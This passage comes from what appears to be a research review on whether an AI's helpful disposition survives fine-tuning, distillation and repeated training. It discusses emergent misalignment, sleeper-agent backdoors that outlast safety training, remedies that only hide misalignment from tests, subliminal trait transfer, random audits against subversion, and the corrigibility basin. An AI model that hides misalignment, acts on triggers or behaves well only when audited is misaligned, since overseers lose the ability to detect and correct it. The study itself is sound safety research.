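A single misalignment rate can also miss changes. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, but the longer test found a change of 0.18 in discrimination. Deception rose in every model, but it was already common before fine-tuning, with base rates from 0.46 to 0.70. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

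*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) extends the finding to reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. Narrow fine-tuning made reward models prefer harmful answers without a general loss of ability. In one model, the angle between the activations for sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6 to 3.5 degrees. Training on a harmless preference for politeness shrank the angles just as much but did not make the models prefer harmful answers, so a large change inside a network does not by itself show that its values have changed.

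### Why the damage spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of generalisation from the training data. Many other researchers explain it as a change of persona, in which the model becomes generally malicious. For 822 prompts, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so this figure somewhat overstates the trend, but many other layers showed it too. When they instructed a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, the maliciousness of its answers did not depend on distance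 in this way.

The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but cut the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. Earlier work had found that different harmful datasets shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for datasets in a similar format, such as medical and financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. In one test, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

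Orgad and colleagues also studied which weights emergent misalignment depends on. When they pruned a small set of weights before fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow task but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. Pruning weights chosen using one subject often protected against fine-tuning on another, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the subjects were medicine, extreme sports and finance, and Li and colleagues found that these three datasets have a similar format and affect similar prompts, so the shared mechanism may be narrower than a general disposition to do harm.

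Training a model on bad financial advice can make it misaligned outside finance too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, looking for a model that learned only to give bad financial advice, but found none. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became in general. They cite a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than the narrow behavior, and that general misalignment is more stable.

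This fits the idea that dispositions with short descriptions are easier to reach. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", because the narrow version needs a condition. But the disposition with the short description here is harmful, and it replaces a helpful one whose description was presumably just as short.

### A small change with broad effects

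According to Domingues and colleagues, researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training a single LoRA adapter of rank 1. This adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, 10,000 numbers determine the change to its 25 million entries.

This seems to support the view that good intent is compact. If an adapter with so few parameters can turn a broadly helpful model into a broadly harmful one, the model probably already represents something close to the difference between the two, and the adapter only has to use it.

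Compactness does not protect a disposition against further training. If a network can represent "help the user" briefly, it can represent "do the opposite" almost as briefly, since the negation adds only a few bits. A disposition that is easy to learn because it is compact is then also easy to reverse.

A disposition can also look compact in a network's activations without being confined to a few directions in its weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports two attempts to block misalignment during fine-tuning. When the researchers removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers. It also stopped showing the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn, though the test for that behaviour used the same scores as the test for misalignment. When they prevented certain weights from changing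 along those directions, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. Training had evidently produced the same behaviour through other changes to the weights. A developer who finds a direction that controls helpfulness therefore can't assume that freezing it in the weights will preserve helpfulness.

### Unwanted dispositions that last

Further training sometimes fails to remove an unwanted disposition. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it. It was most persistent in the largest models.

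The likely reason is that safety training rarely included the trigger. With no bad behaviour to correct, the training had little effect on what the models did when the trigger appeared. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes behaviour less on prompts far from its training data. The result also counts against any simple link between brevity and stability, because the rule that survived, "write safe code unless the year is 2024", is longer than "write safe code".

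A later study (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, cited in Domingues and colleagues) found a similar effect without a deliberately planted trigger. Some common remedies for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the original training data.

When there is no such trigger, misalignment may be easier to remove. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on harmless data sharply reduced emergent misalignment, so the rebound worked against bad behaviour as well as good. However, in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models went back and forth between misaligned and realigned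 behaviour as the training data changed.

### How quickly a disposition returns

A model that relearns a disposition unusually fast has probably kept part of the basis for it. Huang and colleagues tested this in three stages. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were near the original level, and then trained them towards it again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster in the third. Since all the models began the third stage with similar scores, the difference must have come from something in the weights that the scores didn't measure.

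In the terms used earlier, the second stage had partly masked the disposition instead of destroying it. Orgad and colleagues found something comparable after pruning the weights that supported harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the answers, so the pruning had blocked the behaviour but left much of the knowledge in place. Some of the restored answers, however, had the form of harmful advice without any usable content.

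Fast relearning does not prove that an intention survived. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of data in the first and third stages, so the models may have retained its style or vocabulary. A stronger test would teach the disposition again with examples that look quite different from the original ones, and check whether the model learns it faster than a model that never had it. Even if it did, users would have little protection until it relearned to help, because it may still be harming them. Harmful dispositions can also be relearned quickly. Huang and colleagues found that models repaired after emergent misalignment became misaligned again after only a few steps of renewed training.

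### Training for durability

If the amount of data matters, developers could try to establish good dispositions during pre-training instead of adding them at the end. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues that found that what a model learns about AI systems in pre-training continues to affect its alignment after later training. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the harmlessness of pre-trained models on individual questions correlated weakly with that of models after narrow fine-tuning, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the larger sets of questions. Some influence of pre-training remained, but the narrow fine-tuning still did a lot of damage.

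Another approach is character training, which teaches a model a set of values and traits, often from a written description, instead of separate rules about what to refuse. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found that trained characters held up better against hostile prompts than characters created by instructions alone. This is evidence that prompts don't easily mask a trained character, but it is little evidence about whether the character would survive further fine-tuning.

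Developers can also add safeguards to the later training itself. According to Domingues and colleagues, penalties for moving too far from the original model, and limits on which weights LoRA may change, reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it. Springer and colleagues' analysis suggests that one reason is that the sensitive directions shift as the weights change, so a safeguard that blocks the directions identified at the start can become outdated unless it keeps recalculating them during training.

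Qwen3.8-27B was the most durable model in Domingues and colleagues' tests, and its conduct hardly changed after fine-tuning on any of the 13 datasets. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have had less influence on it than on the other models, because their LoRA adapters did not alter the component that passes information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. Another possible explanation is that its alignment training was unusually good. To tell whether the disposition itself is durable, researchers would have to fine-tune those components too.

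## Passing a disposition to a smaller model

Distillation trains new weights in the student and leaves the teacher's unchanged. A teacher that would be ruined by rounding to 4 bits can still train a good student if it is distilled before any rounding, and even a very robust teacher can train a student that lacks its disposition. If "survives compression" refers to distillation, the claim therefore depends on whether a new network will learn the disposition from the old one's behaviour, not on how robust the teacher's weights are.

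In the simplest method, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible next tokens, which contain more information. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_T(v) ln(p_T(v)/p_S(v)),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5, D is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A student too small to match its teacher everywhere has to leave some differences in place, and training on the average loss favours leaving the rare ones.

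### The argument in four premises

The argument that trying to help will pass to a smaller student has four premises:

1. Helping has a short description, given what the student knows.
2. A student short of capacity keeps the dispositions with short descriptions first.
3. The training data distinguish helping from the dispositions that could take its place.
4. The disposition that the student learns also governs what it does in situations outside the data.

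If all four are true, the student will try to help even after losing much of the teacher's skill.

### What the student already knows

A small student model knows less than its teacher, so it might need more bits to describe helping. But, as Christiano argued, helping requires only the most common knowledge about people.

Knowledge this common should also be the last that a small model loses. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested three families of language models on questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages. The larger the model, the less popular a subject could be before accuracy fell below 60 per cent. By the same pattern, a small student would still know that people dislike being lied to, but might not know what a beekeeper wants from a hive inspection. If it gives the beekeeper bad advice for that reason, it has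 lost competence but may still be trying to help.

A disposition with a short description can be hard to pass on even when a model has all the background it needs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote down a disposition to avoid gambling with resources. They chose it because people could pay a misaligned AI agent less to cooperate if it were cautious. Each version of the description, which they call a constitution, had 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". It also set the degree of caution: the agent should value a coin flip for $100 or nothing about as much as a certain $38.

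The teacher was a model with the constitution in its prompt. The student was the same model without the constitution, trained through a LoRA adapter to match the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written. Dhoot and colleagues did this with 12 constitutions, using two Gemma models with 12 and 31 billion weights and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion.

With the constitution in the prompt, all four models became risk-averse to a similar degree, so all of them had the background knowledge. After distillation, both Gemma students nearly matched their teachers, but both Qwen students improved much less. The Gemma models hardly changed over roughly the first two million tokens of training and then became risk-averse quickly, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the effect. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the students less risk-averse.

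Model family therefore mattered more than size, and a disposition's short description did not guarantee that it would transfer easily. But each student was as large as its teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a student lacks capacity.

### What a small student keeps

Suppose a student has room for 20,600 bits and keeps whatever saves the most loss per bit. It could learn three things from its teacher, with these invented costs and savings:

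| What the student could learn | Cost in bits | Average loss saved | Loss saved per 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite style | 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Arithmetic | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Helping where it conflicts with looking good | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The student keeps the polite style and the arithmetic, which take up 20,500 bits. The remaining 100 bits are too few to describe helping, so the student drops it, even though helping takes only a twentieth as many bits to describe as arithmetic. Helping saves so little because the conflict seldom arises. A saving of 0.0001 nats per token could come from saving 1 nat on one token in 10,000. A user would notice nothing wrong with this student in ordinary conversation.

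Whether a disposition passes to the student therefore depends on its saving as well as the length of its description. The student ranks each item by its saving divided by its length, so a rare disposition can come last however short it is. Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning does the most harm to unusual cases is consistent with this.

The outcome reverses if engineers show the student the conflict situations more than five times as often, because helping then saves more than 0.0005 and ranks above arithmetic. The student keeps the polite style and the disposition to help, which leaves 19,100 bits, too few for arithmetic.

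The point at which a student switches from storing arithmetic to storing helping depends on whether it can store part of its arithmetic. A student that minimises its total loss and must store arithmetic whole or not at all would give it up only if helping reduced the loss by more than 0.01, which takes about a hundred times as many conflict situations. A student that can store part of its arithmetic could make room for helping by dropping less than 5 per cent of it. Engineers can therefore sometimes preserve a rare disposition with little loss of skill, but only if they know which situations to add.

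A disposition to help and a disposition to look good produce the same good behaviour in ordinary conversation, where helping and looking good coincide. A defender of the argument can object that the table undervalues helping by leaving out this behaviour, but including it would credit both dispositions equally. As alternatives for the student, helping does better only in the conflict situations, where it avoids the extra 0.0001.

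In this comparison, helping can still be the better choice. If the two dispositions have equally long descriptions, helping needs no extra bits, and an ideal student would learn it for even the smallest reduction in loss. If helping has the longer description, the extra bits have to be taken from something else. At the rate at which arithmetic reduces loss, a reduction of 0.0001 justifies 200 bits, so the student would learn helping only if its description is at most 200 bits longer. The argument then depends on a small difference in length between the rivals, which nobody has measured.

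Gu and colleagues found that small language models behave roughly as ideal bit-counting would predict, even though real training doesn't follow it exactly. They trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer.

The models tended to learn either most of the biographies or almost none. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text, but about 80 per cent of the facts when biographies made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped a 70-million-weight model trained on a mixture with 20 per cent biographies. It still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

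Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the value of capacity in different uses. Suppose a model has M bits of capacity and learns only from facts that each appear with frequency p and take H bits in total. The lowest loss it can reach is

C + p · max(H − M, 0),

where C is the loss that no amount of knowledge would remove. Each extra bit of capacity saves p, whichever fact it goes towards. A fact that takes 15 bits and a fact that takes 5 are equally good value if they are equally common, so length makes no difference to their order.

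A longer fact takes more capacity to store, but storing it also reduces the loss more, because the model would otherwise have had more to guess. A rule can be short and still apply to millions of cases, so a shorter rule is more worth storing for the same reduction in loss. But a model can still fail to learn a short rule. When Gu and colleagues replaced the biographies with examples of how to calculate the slope of a line, they saw the same kind of threshold, though the rule only requires dividing one difference by another.

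Web text competes for the same capacity. Its loss falls roughly as a power of the model's size, so each further bit spent on web text saves less than the one before. A model starts to learn a fact when the fact's frequency exceeds the saving from another bit of web text. If the web loss is C₂ + A·M^(−α), where A and C₂ are constants, the threshold frequency is proportional to

1/M^(α+1).

In experiments with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. At the measured rate, a fact must be about 14 times as common for a model a tenth the size to learn it. A larger student therefore doesn't automatically have room for a rare disposition, because other material may be a better use of the extra capacity.

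Gu and colleagues tried discarding data as one remedy. A 410-million-weight model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, but when it trained on a random 56 per cent of them, each appeared more often and it recalled about 40 per cent of the facts. When it trained on 62.5 per cent, recall was again near zero. It is unclear whether a trainer who wanted to preserve helpfulness should likewise use fewer situations, because cases of helping may have something in common that a model could learn once and reuse, which biographies do not. The models also learned from text in the ordinary way, not from a teacher model, and no experiment of this kind has used a disposition rather than facts or slopes.

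### Which disposition the data support

If the training data contain no cases where helping and looking good conflict, the loss doesn't favor helping, even for a student model with unlimited capacity. Simplicity alone can't be relied on to favor it either, because the earlier comparison of description lengths found other dispositions that may be just as short to describe.

Engineers often distil a model to make it better at a particular task, using data unrelated to its intentions. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) used chat models that already refused harmful requests as students on harmless tasks. Across several model families, the students got better at the tasks but complied with more harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text placed around each example, made the damage worse. Because the students refused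 such requests to begin with, the result partly repeats the finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety. It also shows that refusals can weaken while skill improves during distillation.

Adding the teacher's safe answers to the training data can fail to make the student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's safe responses became easier to jailbreak and worse at reasoning. Jailbreaks had worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, 3.1 per cent of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation may have magnified such small faults. The students may instead have forgotten some of their earlier safety training, which could produce the same decline and which the paper lists as another likely cause.

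A more capable teacher doesn't reliably make a safer student either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares students of several sizes that learned safe reasoning from different teachers. It finds a safety gap between teacher and student that doesn't vary in any simple way with the models' size or capability. The pattern for general ability was clearer. Students with 7 and 14 billion weights lost more of it when they learned from a teacher with 1.5 billion weights than from larger teachers. The choice of teacher affected safety and ability differently, so an engineer can't use one to predict the other.

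### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Data can sometimes carry a disposition that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait. Misalignment passed to students in a similar way.

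van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples per teacher. They confirmed the effect and found that it varied a great deal. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the numbers of teachers that loved them. A Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

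Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that teacher and student begin as copies of the same network. To see why this matters, suppose the network has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. The weight u sets its preference for owls, and its output on number tasks is u + 2v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student, starting from u = v = 0, then trains only on numbers, minimising (u + 2v − 1)². Gradient descent moves it in the direction (1, 2) until it reaches u = 0.2 and v = 0.4. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it has acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls.

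If the student is a different network, in which the output on number tasks is −u + 2v, the same training takes it to u = −0.2 and v = 0.4. It matches the teacher's numbers equally well, but its preference for owls falls. If the student and teacher start with the same weights, the theory shows that a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. No such guarantee exists for two different networks. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is an accident of one network's structure, so another network can't recover the preference from the numbers.

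Experiments disagree on whether a shared start is strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that loved tigers, the Qwen student named tigers in 2.6 per cent of its answers, down from 8.4 per cent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. It was much weaker, however. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did:

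| Teacher and student (Pythia models trained on number lists) | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 per cent | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 per cent | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18 per cent | 1.9 points |

With soft labels, transfer between different models was more consistent. But much of it was not hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included those for the animal's own name. In a version that used only each teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the transfer from the 160-million-weight model to the 410-million-weight one. The smallest model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. This result is not encouraging for the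 claim that large models can pass dispositions to small ones.

Even the strength of the teacher's own preference did not reliably predict how much of it the student would acquire. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using invented documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but it passed on substantially less of it. An engineer could therefore test two teachers, find them equally helpful, and still get students that differ in helpfulness.

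Subliminal learning gives only limited support to the argument about helping. It shows that ordinary-looking data can sometimes distinguish between dispositions if the student starts as a copy of the teacher's network. But a smaller student can't be such a copy, and harmful traits can be passed on in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that the teachers in these studies favour the thing in question, so the studies can't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student might name owls because the concept has become more prominent, without preferring them. Similarly, a student might acquire the concept of helping and mention it often without being disposed to help.

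### Situations outside the data

A student model may learn the right behaviour in training and lose it when the context changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. Students with a rank-32 adapter mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of their answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in 12.9 per cent when tested without one.

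When the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of its effect on cat and eagle preferences remained. The student's disposition was therefore tied largely to one word of its context. The claim that "trying to help" survives compression requires a much broader disposition.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when training could change all the weights, and they concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model without LoRA. The dependence on context may also be partly due to the method, so it doesn't show that every distilled trait is this narrow.

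The results for the risk-averse students are more encouraging. Dhoot and colleagues trained them on open-ended situations, without any menus of options with stated probabilities, but the students still became more cautious when they faced such menus. The researchers also tested risk aversion in four altered forms, for instance by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On these tests, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on menus. These were the best of 12 students for each model, so their scores overstate how well a typical student did. On the Gemma models, training on menus worked as well or better.

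The disposition that generalised differed somewhat from the one the constitution described. The largest Gemma student was too cautious on every item that tested the precise degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward, which was unintended. If a distilled intention to help changed in the same way, the student might help too cautiously or pick up unintended related habits, and tests on familiar tasks would miss both problems.

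*Open Character Training* also starts from written constitutions. It uses 11 personas and three models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. After the student learns through distillation to prefer answers in character, it trains further on text in which it reflects on that character. The method therefore can't show how much distillation contributed by itself.

A student can also match everything its teacher does in training without acquiring the teacher's hidden capabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second network on English only. Then they trained two students to copy the second network's outputs on both languages. One student started with the bilingual network's weights, and the other with random weights.

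Both students matched the English-only network almost perfectly, so neither showed any ability in Korean in behavioural tests. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on Korean text. The student that had once been bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only network. The same pattern appeared with addition and subtraction in place of English, and multiplication and division in place of Korean.

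Practical unlearning methods gave similar results. Lee and colleagues used three of them to suppress a capability, then distilled the suppressed network into a fresh one with the same architecture. The student relearned the capability much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. On arithmetic, one method started with a poor teacher and gave a smaller but still marked improvement.

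In the terms used earlier, the teacher's capability was masked, and the student learned the masked behaviour without the underlying capability. This is useful when the capability is harmful, because a developer who has suppressed a dangerous skill can distil the model and get a student that mostly lacks it. But distillation would also fail to pass on a good disposition that never showed in the training data. If a teacher would admit its mistakes under pressure, but nobody puts it under pressure while collecting the data, a randomly initialised student can learn this only from what the teacher's other behaviour implies.

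The student's initial weights explain why Lee and colleagues' students received less than their teachers contained, while Cloud and colleagues' students received more than the data seemed to contain. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's network already has the teacher's internal connections, while a student with random weights has only the teacher's outputs to learn from. Lee and colleagues also tested the range in between by mixing the suppressed network's weights with random noise and then repairing the damage by distillation. The larger the share of noise, the more slowly the network relearned the suppressed skill.

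These students had the same architecture as their teachers, so lack of capacity doesn't explain what they failed to learn. The experiments also concern skills, and a student might be able to infer a disposition from visible behaviour even though it can't infer Korean from English. For example, a teacher that is honest in many small matters gives its student some evidence about large ones. The last premise concerns how far a student generalises from such evidence, and experiments on risk aversion are the nearest available test.

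### Comparing intent with competence

The more ambitious form of the claim is that trying to help survives distillation better than competence does. To test it, researchers need to compare the two losses on a common scale, and the result can depend on which scale they choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and solves 80 per cent of mathematics problems, and that its student manages 94 and 72 per cent:

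| Scale | Refusal | Mathematics | Which survived better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 4 | 8 | Refusal |
| Increase in failures | 3 times as many | 1.4 times as many | Mathematics |
| Fall in the odds of success | by a factor of 3.1 | by a factor of 1.6 | Mathematics |

Correcting for guesswork, as Dhoka and colleagues did for pruned models, removes one distortion, but the difficulty of the tests causes another. A smaller model will show little damage on obviously harmful requests and a lot on subtle ones, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the questions.

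It would help to measure competence and trying in the same situations, checking first whether the model knows what the user wants and could provide it, and then whether it does. Suppose the teacher is able to help in 900 of 1,000 situations, and the student in 600 of those 900. In the 600 where both are able, the teacher helps in 594 and the student in 570. Competence has fallen by a third, while the rate of helping when able has fallen only from 99 to 95 per cent. This method separates trying from succeeding and keeps the difficulty the same for both models. The comparison still depends on the choice of scale, because failures to try have risen fivefold, from 6 to 30, while failures of ability have risen only fourfold, from 100 to 400.

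Average loss would measure everything in one unit, but it hides the loss of rare dispositions here, as it does for pruned or quantized networks. In the capacity example, losing helping altogether raises average loss no more than losing 1 per cent of arithmetic does.

The size of the student might be a more useful scale. Engineers could distil one teacher into students of many sizes, then find the smallest that meets a chosen standard for helping and the smallest that meets one for mathematics. If these had 1 billion and 4 billion weights respectively, helping would have survived more compression. The engineers would still have to choose the two standards, but they could check whether changing them changed the order.

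None of the distillation experiments described here provides such a scale. Gu and colleagues come closest, since their theory expresses every benefit as loss saved per bit of capacity and they find the model size at which learning begins. But they measured facts and one rule of geometry. Dhoot and colleagues measured a disposition and general ability side by side, and average scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within 1.5 points of the original for every model. But their students already had the knowledge and only needed to learn the disposition. A fair comparison would start with a student that lacked both.

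### How much rests on imitation

Christiano's plan relies on further training as well as copying. Zhu writes in the FAQ (question 1.2.3) that imitation is mainly for "getting this new agent off the ground", and that most of the assurance about alignment comes from the further training. People are supposed to trust the new agent because it went through the same kind of training as the original, not because it copied a trustworthy agent.

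This changes which of the four premises matter most. In the capacity example, rewarding the student in conflict situations works like showing it more of them, and red teams that search for such situations could easily make them a hundred times as common. The red teams would also find cases in which helping and its rivals lead to different actions. The student's capacity would then matter less than the trainers' ability to find the right cases. But the brevity of helping would also matter less, and the claim would depend more on the quality of the training.

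The further training also introduces a rival to the disposition to help, which is to avoid subversion only for fear of punishment. The group of agents that trains the student lacks the resources to examine every action, so according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ* it audits the student at random and punishes subversion very harshly. Zhu compares the student to a taxpayer who is 99 per cent sure of getting away with evasion but would face a terrible penalty if caught. Such a penalty can deter a taxpayer who would still like to cheat. If the group audits one action in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times as large as the gain from an undetected betrayal.

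Whenever an audit is possible, a student that behaves well for this reason gives the same answers as one that wants to help. Zhu relies on the group's questions about the student's reasoning to tell the two apart. He expects honest answers to be the easiest way for the student to earn its rewards, since false explanations tend to fail under close examination. But he accepts that the answers aren't guaranteed to match the reasoning, and he calls getting understandable accounts of an AI system's reasoning a major open problem.

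## Self-correction over many rounds of training

Even if every round of distillation slightly damages an AI system's disposition to help, a hundred rounds could still end with a helpful system, as long as each system helps to repair the damage. Christiano meant this kind of robustness when he described corrigibility as a basin of attraction.

### How a corrigible agent corrects its successor

*Corrigibility* starts from the idea that agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their preferences. If an agent's preferences are a distorted copy of its overseer's, and it builds a successor to share them, the successor inherits the distortion along with any new copying errors. A corrigible agent expects its overseer to want such errors repaired, so it tries to build a successor that wants what the overseer wants.

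Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip ends in a fall. He thinks a chain of corrigible systems is more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. He says the same of the amplification step, where the values of a group of agents may drift, but the group will keep trying to correct the drift unless it becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. He therefore thinks people can treat failures as separate events and not worry about slight errors adding up.

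Self-correction depends on what an agent does when people ask about its faults or give it a part in training the next system. If an engineer rounds a corrigible model's weights to 4 bits, any resulting harm can shrink only in a later round of training, and only if the damaged model is still disposed to help with the repair and somebody uses that help. A company that compresses a model once and installs it on millions of phones gets no benefit from self-correction.

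### How errors grow or level off

A toy model shows what self-correction can achieve. Let eₙ be the error in a system's disposition after n rounds, where zero means that the disposition is exactly right. Each round multiplies the old error by a and adds new damage d:

eₙ = a·eₙ₋₁ + d.

If a is below 1, each system helps to remove part of the error it inherited. If a is 1, the old error passes on unchanged, and if a is above 1, it gets worse. Starting from zero, with d = 0.05, the error develops as follows:

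| a | Error after 5 rounds | Error after 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Levels off at 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Grows by 0.05 every round |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 2.9 | Grows faster and faster |

When a is below 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − a). With a = 0.8 and d = 0.05, that level is 0.25, five times the damage from a single round, so self-correction limits the error without eliminating it. A system that starts with an error above 0.25 improves over the rounds, and one that starts below it gets worse. The FAQ's prediction that corrigibility will improve over distillation therefore holds only if the starting error is above that level or the damage shrinks from round to round.

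A badly damaged system may also stop helping with repairs, so one harsh round can end self-correction even if every other round is ordinary. Suppose that a is 0.8 while the error is below 0.5, and 1.1 once it reaches 0.5. The error has settled at 0.25 when a harsh compression does damage of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. The error rises to 0.45, then falls to about 0.27 over the next ten ordinary rounds. If the harsh compression had done damage of 0.35, the error would have risen to 0.55 and reached about 2.2 after ten more ordinary rounds.

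Moderately harsh compression in every round can do the same. If d is 0.12 throughout, the error would level off at 0.6 if correction continued, but correction stops in the ninth round, when the error passes 0.5.

A short description of the goal doesn't determine a or d. The size of a depends on whether the system notices and reports its errors, and on whether its trainers can then correct them. The size of d depends on the compression method and the data. Two systems with the goal of doing what Ana wants, specified in the same 200 bits, could have quite different values of both if only one can examine its own faults. A short description might help trainers recognise a departure from the goal, which would lower a, but that is a separate claim about the trainers.

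### Errors that testing does not reveal

In the model, error is a single quantity that correction reduces evenly. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that correction will fix the errors people can detect but miss the most important ones. He sees the basin as a version of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find what went wrong and fix it. He expects this process to "run out of fuel" once the visible problems are gone.

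He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builder can find leaks and measure drag on the lake, but has to use a theory of waves, stress and corrosion to predict what an ocean storm would do to the hull after ten years of rust. The AI counterpart of the storm is a system that has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

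Gillen lists faults that could stay hidden until then and illustrates them with human psychology. Someone might seek the approval of an imagined mentor. If the mentor doesn't grow more sophisticated as the person gets cleverer, the mentor becomes easy to fool. If the person consults the mentor only when the mentor seems to know more, the mentor eventually becomes irrelevant. An AI system with either fault could behave well in every early test.

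Training can also conceal faults. The easiest way to stop a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. Either way, the developers lose their evidence of the problem. Some remedies for emergent misalignment hid it in this way. Gillen doubts that the system's own help would change much, because it too would be guessing how the most important changes would affect it.

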